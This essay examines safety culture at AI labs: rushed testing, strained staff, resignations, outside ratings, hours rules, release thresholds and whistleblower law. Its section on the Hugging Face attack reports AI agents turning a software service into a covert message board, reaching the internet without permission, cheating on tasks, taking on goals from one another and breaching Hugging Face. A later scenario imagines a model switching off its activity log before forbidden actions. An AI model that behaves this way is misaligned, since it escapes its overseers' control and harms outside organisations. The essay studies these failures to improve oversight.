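Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI go back to 2024. The Washington Post reported that staff had to fit safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its launch that May, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with the model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

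Automation can replace some of the lost time by running tests faster. *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its own accident in July 2026, describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. If the rate was the same for every model, a tester who ran the challenge only ten times would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 50 runs, the chance would have been about 1%. A lab with enough computers can do 50 runs in an afternoon, but people still need days or weeks to read them, understand why an agent misbehaved and design a follow-up test.

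The reports about GPT-4o and o3 are now old, and there is little public information about how long testers get today. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, but it did not say how many days the testing lasted. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute altogether. The government responded only that Anthropic and the institute continued to work closely together. Whether testers receive a model at all matters more than whether they get one week or three.

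Other outsiders have gained more time for their assessments. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining training and internal use as well as finished models. thezvi welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that it falls short of the access Sam Altman had promised. Four months is still far longer than the few days that some testers reported in 2025. A team present during training can also raise a problem before anyone has announced a release date.

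Governments differ in how much testing they can afford. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the US counterpart of the UK institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. That implies about $80 million for the UK institute. Even a well-funded team can have too little time to test if the lab sets the deadline.

De Zoete and Burnikell, the UK institute's directors, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* concern AI's growing role in building its successors and the "significant limitations" of current safety techniques, but don't mention staffing or testing time. The evidence for tight schedules at the institute therefore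 still comes mainly from the anonymous accounts of stress leave.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's account of the attack is the most detailed description so far of how a lab's staff handled early warnings. The agents were taking a test of their ability to break into software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a service that supplied them with software into a message board and later used it to get online.

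| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the incident in July were unaware of the board |
| Saturday, June 27 | Responders traced an alert to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
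| Sunday, July 5 | Agents had taken control of the software service, which had crashed the night before | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| Sunday, July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, Universal Time, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

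Responders had identified the message board on June 27. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the next incident didn't know it existed or understand the implications of agents communicating. NASA's mission managers likewise knew about the foam strike but not how worried some of their engineers were. In both cases, people in the organisation had important information that didn't reach those deciding whether to stop.

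OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to the models' behaviour, gaps in safeguards and weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs. The models had learned to cheat, kept working on apparently impossible tasks and took on goals from one another. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

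OpenAI did not name haste, staffing or fatigue as a cause, but it may yet do so, because it is still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its response. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the shorter public summary, published the same day, it used the slightly stronger "should have".

Several details are consistent with pressure as an explanation. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and July 5 was part of a national holiday weekend. Weekend teams are often smaller and have fewer senior colleagues to consult. But OpenAI hasn't published how many people were on call, how long they had been working or whether anyone had asked for quick results.

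The same details could fit an explanation in which nobody was rushed or tired. When an alert about hacking turns out to come from a hacking test, people naturally conclude that the test is working. Staff fixed the faults they knew about before resuming, and the agents then found new ones. That would be a failure of imagination, which more rest might not have prevented.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Leaving these tasks in isn't good evidence of haste. A team with more time might have removed them, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell whether such a task is impossible.

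Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized human failure more, reporting that the company had missed some warnings and not acted on others. It didn't attribute these failures to workload either. People who blame the race between labs are inferring this from the circumstances, which is plausible but doesn't explain what the on-call staff were thinking on June 27.

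Since the attack, OpenAI has expected its responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

### What investigators were allowed to examine

METR couldn't determine whether pressure had contributed, because that question was outside its investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the range of dates they examined. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack.

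The researchers had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI systems to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting choices, but it stood by its findings.

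The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, in which researchers could interview staff and rerun the models involved. The Columbia board similarly ran an experiment, firing foam at a shuttle wing panel. The foam made a large hole, which ended most of the argument about the physical cause. The board also needed interviews because the test couldn't show why managers ignored a warning.

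Less is known about how pressure affected the other incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's three breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A misconfiguration explains how a model could reach the outside world, but not whether the person who set up the test was rushed, badly trained or unlucky.

The incident at the UK institute, AISI, suggests that a strained organisation can still respond quickly, at least on a weekday and when the warning is clear. Employees there had reportedly taken stress leave. According to AISI, its security team still noticed unusual data transfers on Tuesday, July 28, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done.

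### Less willingness to speak up

An engineer who raises a concern has to write it up straight away, interrupt people and perhaps delay a release. The benefit is uncertain, since most odd results turn out to be harmless. Time pressure makes the extra work and delay more disruptive without making the concern any less likely to be right, so she doesn't give some warnings that she would have given in a quiet month.

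Companies can also penalise employees financially for speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from it. The agreements applied only to people who were leaving, but they may also have affected those who stayed, because colleagues who had signed couldn't tell them about problems that had led them to leave.

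Some lab staff now speak openly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a research team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He was speaking for himself, not the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks added that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, it may be because senior people know more, or because they have less to lose by admitting concern. Other staff were more cautious and signed that summer's open letter anonymously.

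It is also easier to say in public that AI might kill everyone, which is a familiar opinion at Anthropic, than to tell a colleague that her test is unsafe. Telling her could embarrass her and hold up her work that week, but a warning like that might have stopped the agents in June.

The new evaluators inside OpenAI may hear such concerns, but they can't always pass them on. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee says that managers cut a test short, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as documents, to publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

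Counting reported problems is a poor way to measure openness. In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-led units recorded more errors. Their nurses seemed more willing to report mistakes, so the true error rates may have been no higher. Similarly, a lab that discloses four incidents may be more careless than one that discloses none, or it may be looking harder.

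### Three resignations

Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon all left frontier labs with public criticism, but their complaints were different.

Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team as a separate unit, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month. His complaint about computing power is the easiest of the three resignation claims to check. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it.

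Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter of February 2026 that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example of a decision that pressure had changed. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work. It also corrected some of the headlines by pointing out that he hadn't been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards, but its reply didn't address what he had written about pressure.

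Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like.

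Two of Coxon's colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, said publicly that they shared his fear of the technology. Marks wrote that labs keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Neither endorsed Coxon's charge that Anthropic itself was irresponsible. Both decided to stay, though they seem to have seen much the same facts as he did.

None of these resignations shows that tired staff made worse decisions. Leike's resignation is evidence about how OpenAI divided up its computing power, and Coxon's is evidence about the reasons labs give for racing. Sharma came closest to describing pressure on everyday choices but was also the vaguest.

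### The loss of experienced staff

Departure rates are better evidence about a lab than three famous exits. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. That is a loss of about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These estimates cover all kinds of staff and predate the events of 2026, so they can't show whether safety researchers leave faster than others or whether the summer's incidents drove people out.

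The best-known figure for departures among safety staff is older and less reliable. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI at OpenAI had left, including him. The number was his own count. If it was roughly right, safety staff left at far above the company's normal rate.

People who leave a safety team take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which tests gave false reassurance last year or which manager will listen at short notice. When they move to another lab, as Leike did, the field keeps their skills, but their old team still loses that knowledge. NASA had a similar problem. The shuttle programme had cut its workforce by about 40% in the decade before Columbia's last flight.

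The labs are growing, and growth can dilute experience more than resignations do. Suppose a safety team of 30 loses six people in a year and hires until it has 60. Then 36 of the 60, or 60%, are new. If nobody had left, half would still be new. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment, and Anthropic made a similar move that autumn. These transfers give safety teams more people immediately, but the newcomers haven't yet seen which warning signs turned out to matter.

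### What outside ratings measure

Outsiders can't watch a lab at work, so they mostly rate what it has written down. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation from the policy and their reasoning for each score, so that others could check it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

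The governance section covers risk culture alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. Good governance therefore does not require a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Most had no senior executive whose job was to manage risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

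Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear reason, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, for example, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Vaughan described engineers who compared each new flaw with the last one they had accepted. If labs compare their precautions with one another's, standards could gradually slip across the whole industry in the same way, and each company could truthfully claim to be no worse than the rest.

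The scores measure whether a company has made a promise, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. A lab with an excellent written policy could still ignore its on-call team at weekends. Anthropic's score also predates the version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns about extreme risks from AI, assesses companies more broadly. It collects evidence on 33 indicators, from safety research to governance, and a panel of independent experts grades each company. In July 2025 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. OpenAI was then the only one of the seven companies in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. Publication lets employees and outsiders check the rules, but it doesn't show whether anyone has used them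 safely.

A direct way to measure risk culture would be to ask staff whether they have recently kept quiet about a safety problem, and whether they know who can stop a test. OpenAI's plan to clarify who has that authority suggests that some of its staff would not have known before the attack.

### Does fear of catastrophe make a lab safer?

One might expect people who take catastrophe seriously to build a stronger safety culture, as the US Navy did after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documentary evidence that each critical part is sound, however good the submarine's record. Inspectors don't answer to the people responsible for the schedule, and regular training reminds staff of the Thresher. The Navy hasn't lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, and the board that investigated the Columbia space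 shuttle accident recommended the programme to NASA as a model.

Anthropic's record offers some support for the same idea. Its staff talk about extinction more openly than most, and it had the highest scores in both ratings and the best retention in SignalFire's estimates. In 2026 it also held back a powerful model that it could have sold. Staff who didn't believe in the danger might have objected more to the lost revenue.

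But the belief didn't prevent Anthropic's own breaches, and Coxon thinks it makes the race worse. To someone who thinks a careful lab must stay ahead, even a shortcut that saves a week can look like a safety measure. An employee at a company that cared only about profit could see that speed and safety were in conflict, but at Anthropic she may hear that going fast is how to be safe, which is harder to argue with. That argument might be correct, but it removes one of the usual reasons for slowing down.

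Fear can also direct attention to the wrong problems. Researchers who study organisations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, have found that staff there are preoccupied with small failures and report even a misplaced tool or a gauge that reads slightly high. A lab employee who lies awake worrying about superintelligence may pay little attention to a password that hundreds of agents share, because it seems trivial by comparison. Agents at OpenAI used such a password to build their first message board.

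Comparing teams within the same lab would be a better way to test whether worrying about catastrophe improves safety habits. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't settle the question, because the companies differ in much more than their employees' fears. If teams that worry more also stop more tests over minor anomalies and close fewer alerts without an explanation, the worry is probably improving their habits. If they behave like other teams, it isn't changing how they work.

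## What could reduce the strain or protect decisions from it

Counselling, leave and lighter workloads can help people under strain. Release rules and independent reviewers are meant to keep decisions sound even when the people involved are exhausted. Supporting staff can't replace these safeguards, because a well-rested team can still release a dangerous model to beat a rival, and the safeguards can't replace that support, because they don't relieve the strain itself.

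### Helping individuals or changing the job

In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), William Fleming of the University of Oxford compared workers who had used resilience training, mindfulness classes, wellbeing apps or similar programmes with workers who hadn't. Among the 46,336 people he studied in 233 British organisations, those who had used the programmes were no better off on any of several measures of wellbeing. Some programmes were associated with slightly lower wellbeing, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *“More ambition” needed to improve workplace wellbeing, research suggests* (2024).

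The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show how participants would have felt without the programmes. If unhappy people are more likely to sign up, a programme that helps can appear to have no effect. Suppose participants start at 5 on a ten-point scale, everyone else starts at 6, and the programme adds a point. A survey taken afterwards would find both groups at 6.

Selection can also make a programme look more effective than it is. *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a randomised trial of a workplace wellness scheme that found few benefits, and whose participants were already healthier than non-participants. It also discusses a trial of a mindfulness app that helped its users, but only about 13% of the workforce had volunteered. If uptake at a lab were similar, the app would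 not help about seven in eight employees.

Changing the job itself has somewhat better support, though the studies disagree. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) combined 20 comparisons covering 1,550 doctors. Training for individual doctors, such as mindfulness, reduced emotional exhaustion by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes to schedules, workload or teamwork reduced it by 0.45. On the usual 54-point scale, where doctors in the control groups scored about 18, the training lowered scores by less than 2 points and the job changes lowered them by 4.

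*Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024) found nearly the reverse among junior doctors. Individual programmes had a small benefit (0.25), and organisational changes had no significant effect. But only eight of the 33 studies tested organisational changes, too few to rule out a real effect. Many studies of individual programmes had no separate control group and lost a large share of their participants. A communication course in the Philippines lost 42 of its 59 doctors. If those who left were the ones it hadn't helped, the results would overstate its benefit.

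The most useful guide for a lab is probably *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment* (Aust, Møller and colleagues, 2023), which assessed 52 earlier reviews. It found the strongest evidence for changes to working time, especially giving people more say over their schedules, which mainly improved work-life balance. There was moderate evidence for giving people more control over the work itself, though this tended to help less when the employer's real aim was to save money. Results for leadership training were contradictory. Much of this research comes from health care, but a lab could easily try letting an engineer swap an on-call weekend, or drop one project before she takes on another. *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout* found that combining organisational changes with other measures reduced burnout more than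 organisational changes alone.

Fleming studied programmes meant to prevent problems in a general workforce, so this evidence is no reason to withhold treatment from people who are already ill. Someone with severe depression needs a doctor more than changes to their work schedule. Support from colleagues may matter more at a lab than elsewhere, because secrecy limits what staff can tell their friends, but this is a guess.

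Most public information about the support employers offer comes from recruitment material. OpenAI's job advertisements have listed mental-health support and several company-wide closures a year. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised at least 25 days' leave and extra breaks for whole teams, and some of its staff were reportedly receiving counselling in September 2026. When a whole office closes, nobody returns to a week of messages from colleagues who kept working, as can happen after individual leave. But advertisements don't show how many people use the support or whether managers disapprove when they do.

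### Shorter shifts and more handovers

Limiting hours seems the obvious remedy for exhaustion, and two large randomised trials in American hospitals have tested a version of it. Rules introduced in 2011 cut the longest shifts for first-year trainees to 16 hours and gave trainees more time off between shifts (PSNet, *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training*, 2017). In each trial, some training programmes kept these rules and others could waive them.

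The FIRST trial compared flexible duty hours with the standard rules across 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients. Flexible hours didn't lead to worse results for patients, according to HealthDay's *Flexible duty hour policies don't harm patient outcomes* (2016). The rate of death or serious complications was 9.1% with flexible hours and 9.0% with the standard rules.

The iCOMPARE trial did the same in 63 internal medicine programmes. Its protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, describes a test of whether 30-day death rates would rise more under flexible hours than under standard ones. The rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. This narrowly met the trial's criterion, which allowed flexible hours to be worse by up to one percentage point.

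Neither trial shows that fatigue is harmless. Both groups in each trial could work up to 80 hours a week, so the trials compared two ways of scheduling a very long week. *The Recovery Deficit* objects that both groups in iCOMPARE were short of sleep. First-year trainees slept an average of 6.85 hours a night under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes. A lab deciding between 50 and 80 hours a week can learn very little from these trials.

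The trials are more useful for showing how a shorter shift can do harm. When a doctor goes home, someone else takes over her patients. She may have noticed that one of them looked slightly worse than an hour ago and not written it down. Insurance Journal (2016) quoted a warning that handovers at bad moments risk losing critical information. In FIRST, 46% of trainees under the standard rules reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32% under flexible rules. Henry, in *Findings on flexible duty hours for medical residents*, reported that flexible hours improved continuity of care but left trainees less satisfied with their rest.

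*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies. In the randomised trials, shorter shifts made no significant difference to patient deaths. In the wider set of studies, shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death, but many of those studies compared years before and after a new rule, when other parts of medicine were also improving. The benefit to the doctors is easier to believe. One study linked the 2011 limits on shifts to 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects.

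Cutting hours without cutting work can lead to more mistakes. In a 2020 trial in six children's intensive care units, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that trainees on shorter shifts made serious errors more often, at 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. They also each had more patients, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. A lab that shortens its evaluators' hours but keeps the same launch date and number of tests could have the same problem.

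Better handovers are a cheaper fix. Amy Starmer and colleagues trained staff in nine hospitals to use a fixed format when handing over patients, and reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23%. They compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so something else may have contributed to the drop. At OpenAI, the people handling the July incident might have learned about the agents' message board from a handover like that.

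### Rules fixed before the pressure starts

A team can decide in a quiet month which test results would stop a release. When a launch is pending, tired people only have to check the results against that rule rather than work out how much risk is acceptable.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that fixing the standard for success in advance changes conclusions. In a 2015 study of large American heart trials, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome publicly, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Treatments and comparisons also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but researchers seem to find success more often when they can choose how to measure it after seeing the data.

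Even a clear threshold can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a lab holds back any model that switches off its activity log in 3 or more of 200 test runs. A model that does so 2% of the time would pass by luck about 24% of the time, and a model that does so only 0.5% of the time would fail about 8% of the time. More runs, with the same 1.5% cutoff, would reduce both errors. A threshold also covers only dangers that someone thought of beforehand.

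Companies' published rules are usually much vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that many relied on words such as "severe". A company can also rewrite a rule once it becomes inconvenient. In August 2025 xAI changed many uses of "would" in its policy to "may", and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though it published its reasons at length. A lab could make such changes harder by applying a weaker rule only to models it has not yet begun to train, so that nobody can loosen a standard to allow a particular launch.

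When development runs late and the launch date stays fixed, the whole delay comes out of final testing. A lab can protect that time by promising a minimum testing period, such as ten working days with the finished model, so that a late model delays the launch. A team could still get around the rule by changing the model on day nine and calling the change too small to restart the testing period, or by filling the ten days with easy tests.

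The period does not protect anyone from a model the company already uses internally, and July's attack on Hugging Face came from internal testing. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed labs in 2025, one company said it completed outside safety tests only after broad internal deployment, and one said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use.

### Who else takes part in the decision

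Someone with a launch target has a reason to read an unclear result generously, so a lab can give the release decision to someone who has no such target. Most companies have written down how they make these decisions, and ten of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 50% or more for this. The power to refuse a release is less secure. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can decide without it, although a committee of the board can reverse their decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and release decisions. Someone in such a role probably still owns shares in the company, and sees only what the testing team passes up.

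A second reviewer can catch what a tired colleague missed if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of real problems and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But if 20% of problems get past everyone at the company because they all trust the same faulty tool, and each reviewer still misses 30% overall, both will miss about 21%, even if their other errors are unrelated. A second review helps most when the reviewer sees the raw runs before hearing her colleague's conclusion and isn't tired from the same week of work.

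External evaluators working inside a lab are less likely to share its staff's blind spots, and they don't lose a bonus if a launch is delayed. Who chooses and pays them matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In a randomised experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution.

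Labs still mostly invite their own AI evaluators and set the terms, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. None of the 12 companies promised to let outsiders publish their findings without interference, and METR and Apollo both accepted limits on what they could reveal about OpenAI.

There is no direct evidence yet that any of these safeguards prevents bad releases, but experts largely agree on them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts, and 98% wanted labs to assess risks before release and to let third parties audit their models. Respondents from the labs supported the 50 proposed practices more strongly than academics did. The proposal to avoid sudden jumps in capability, which would constrain what labs build as well as how they test it, drew the most opposition,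 at 16%.

Any safeguard can also become a formality. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a short safety checklist. Ontario then made checklists compulsory, and a 2014 study of 101 hospitals there found no significant change in deaths. The most likely explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

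### Legal protection for speaking up

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Contracts can't forbid such reports. The biggest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their complaint.

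The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and other employees, such as product engineers, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegality. The danger reported must also be "specific and substantial" and connected to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to the press, so Jacob Coxon's public accusations wouldn't qualify.

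In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. An employer who dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The directive can also protect a person who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has also run an online tool for anonymous reports.

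The European protection covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not help someone who fears a danger that the Act permits. Most frontier-lab staff work in the United States or Britain, not the EU. Google DeepMind's London employees and the government's testers rely on a 1998 British law that protects disclosures about dangers to health and safety but has no provisions specific to AI. Legal remedies are slow in all three places, and an employee who wins her case after two years may have spent that time without a job in a small industry where many people know why she left.

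### Two days before a launch

A lab plans to release a model at noon on Thursday. On Tuesday evening an evaluator, on her eleventh working day in a row, finds that the model switched off its activity log in 3 of 200 runs. The logging tool has crashed before, so the cause may be harmless. She tells the product manager, who says that the tool always does that and that customers are waiting. They agree to launch and look into it next week.

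Counselling would have changed almost nothing about that conversation, though it might be why she was still well enough to be at work. With a limit on hours, she would have gone home on Saturday and a fresher colleague would have found the three runs. These runs left no error message. She built the test, so she knows that a crash would have left one, but her colleague would need the handover note to say so.

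With the threshold described above, three runs are enough to stop the launch, so nobody has to win an argument at nine in the evening. The manager could still say that the log stopped because the tool crashed, not because the model switched it off. The rule therefore has to count unexplained cases as failures.

A ten-day testing period would have helped earlier. If the finished model arrived last Friday, nobody could have scheduled the launch for this Thursday, and the evaluator would have more than a week left to investigate. She could run the test another 800 times overnight. If the log goes off in 12 of those runs, the rate is still 1.5%, and the team can spend the remaining days finding out why.

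A second reviewer who opens the raw runs might notice that logging stopped each time just before the model tried something it wasn't allowed to do. An outside evaluator who was there during training might remember the same behaviour from a month ago, when the team also blamed the tool. Both would take this to the person who decides on the release. That person has no launch target, but would otherwise have received only one line saying "minor logging issue".

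If the chief executive overrules everyone and launches, the evaluator could go to the attorney general in California, but three odd runs would hardly prove a specific and substantial danger. Her case would be stronger if the threshold were in the company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so launching would then be a breach she could report. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as one. The requirement also gives companies a reason not to publish such a precise threshold.

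Or suppose the launch waits and the tool turns out to be at fault. The company has lost five days with no visible benefit, and at the next planning meeting someone suggests raising the limit from three runs to six. With that seemingly small change, a model that switches off its log 2% of the time would pass the test 79% of the time, up from 24%.
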